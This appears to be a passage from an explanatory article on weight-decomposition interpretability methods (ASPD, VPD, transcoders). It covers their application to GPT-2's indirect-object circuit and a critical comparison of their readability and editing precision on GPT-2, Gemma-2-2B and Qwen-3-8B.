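Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on a known circuit, which Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". According to the earlier work, some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information to later heads and steer them away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

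Cao and colleagues decomposed the model's 72 attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components. To find connections between them, they used Olah and colleagues' formula for expected residual attribution (ERA), with weight components in place of features. The formula therefore still misses connections that keep a component switched off.

In an induction head in the sixth layer, the researchers found a query component that is active on names and a key component that is active on tokens following names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. The head's output component and one from a head that detects repeated tokens were among the strongest inputs to an S-inhibition head in the ninth layer. When the researchers subtracted one query component and one key component from the S-inhibition head's weights, its attention to the second "John" fell sharply.

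This account is more detailed than a list of heads, and the edits to the weights support parts of it. But the researchers already knew which heads to look in, so the experiment doesn't show that ASPD would have led them to the circuit. Some components were also less specific than expected. For example, the induction head has a component for tokens that follow any name, while the task seems to need one for the token after "John". Several similar components are still only partly understood.

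### Conflicting results for VPD

Cao and colleagues also compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They used the input matrix of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, an MLP output matrix from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix from the middle of Qwen-3-8B. Each method trained on 2 billion tokens. A language model then tried to find the intruder among five passages for 200 components per method, where guessing would again score 0.20:

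| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for a single matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD, any importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with ASPD's output loss, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On Gemma, ASPD scored 0.62 and VPD did no better than chance. But Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD about as readable as ordinary transcoders.

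Part of the disagreement comes from the threshold for importance scores. The main comparison by Cao and colleagues counted every score above zero, which Bushnaq and colleagues had already found to work badly. With a threshold of 0.1, VPD and the transcoder were practically equal on GPT-2 small, as the earlier results would predict. On the two larger models, raising the threshold to 0.1 hardly helped.

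Cao and colleagues blame the distance between the matrix and the final prediction. VPD evaluates a component by its effect on the model's output, and in a deep model that effect has to pass through many layers. ASPD compares its components with the output of the matrix itself. Adding this local comparison to VPD improved its scores on the larger models, and on Gemma, with the 0.1 threshold, the improved version beat the transcoder. But distance can't be the whole explanation. The GPT-2 matrix is in the first of 12 layers and the Gemma matrix is in the middle of 26, so a similar number of layers follow each, yet VPD did much better on GPT-2.

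Decomposing only a single matrix may matter more. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices together and masked several at once. If masks affect only one matrix in a large model, the rest of the network may make up for most of the damage. The final prediction would then contain little information about how to split that matrix.

Another possible cause is that VPD needs careful tuning, especially of the importance loss. Cao and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.00001 on all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues had used 0.0002 on theirs. The right value depends on the model, so the lower weight wasn't necessarily a mistake. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight automatically during training to reach the intended sparsity, but VPD's scores did not improve. They also trained VPD on far fewer tokens than the original work did.

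The components that VPD produced on Gemma had barely begun to specialise, which suggests that training went wrong. On average, two VPD components shared 44% of the token types that activated either one, compared with 3% for ASPD. The low score therefore shows that this recipe failed on this matrix, but it is weak evidence about what a well-trained decomposition of Gemma would look like.

The other tests in the comparison relied on SAEs. Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of each matrix, chose some of its latents as targets, and deleted the components that most affected them from the model's weights. They then measured what share of the total change in latent activations fell on the targets. For single targets in Qwen-3-8B, the results were:

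| Method | Share of the change on the target | Compared with deleting random components |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 5.3% | 6.7 times as much |
| Transcoder for a single matrix | 5.0% | 2.5 times as much |
| VPD | 2.0% | 0.9 times as much |

Both ASPD and the transcoder made more targeted edits than VPD, whose chosen components did no better than random ones. But about 95% of the change still fell on untargeted latents. ASPD and the transcoder were almost equal in absolute terms, and on Gemma the transcoder beat its random baseline by more than ASPD beat its own. The test favours methods that learn from activations, since it defines a precise edit as one that changes few SAE latents. If SAEs don't find the model's own features, a change to only one mechanism could alter many latents and score badly.

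Both teams trained the competing method themselves, and neither had much reason to spend weeks tuning it. There don't seem to be any independent replications of VPD or ASPD yet. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* predates both methods and builds on SPD. The GPT-2 matrix is the closest thing to a confirmed result so far, because two teams that favoured different methods both found VPD about as readable as a transcoder once they ignored importance scores below 0.1.
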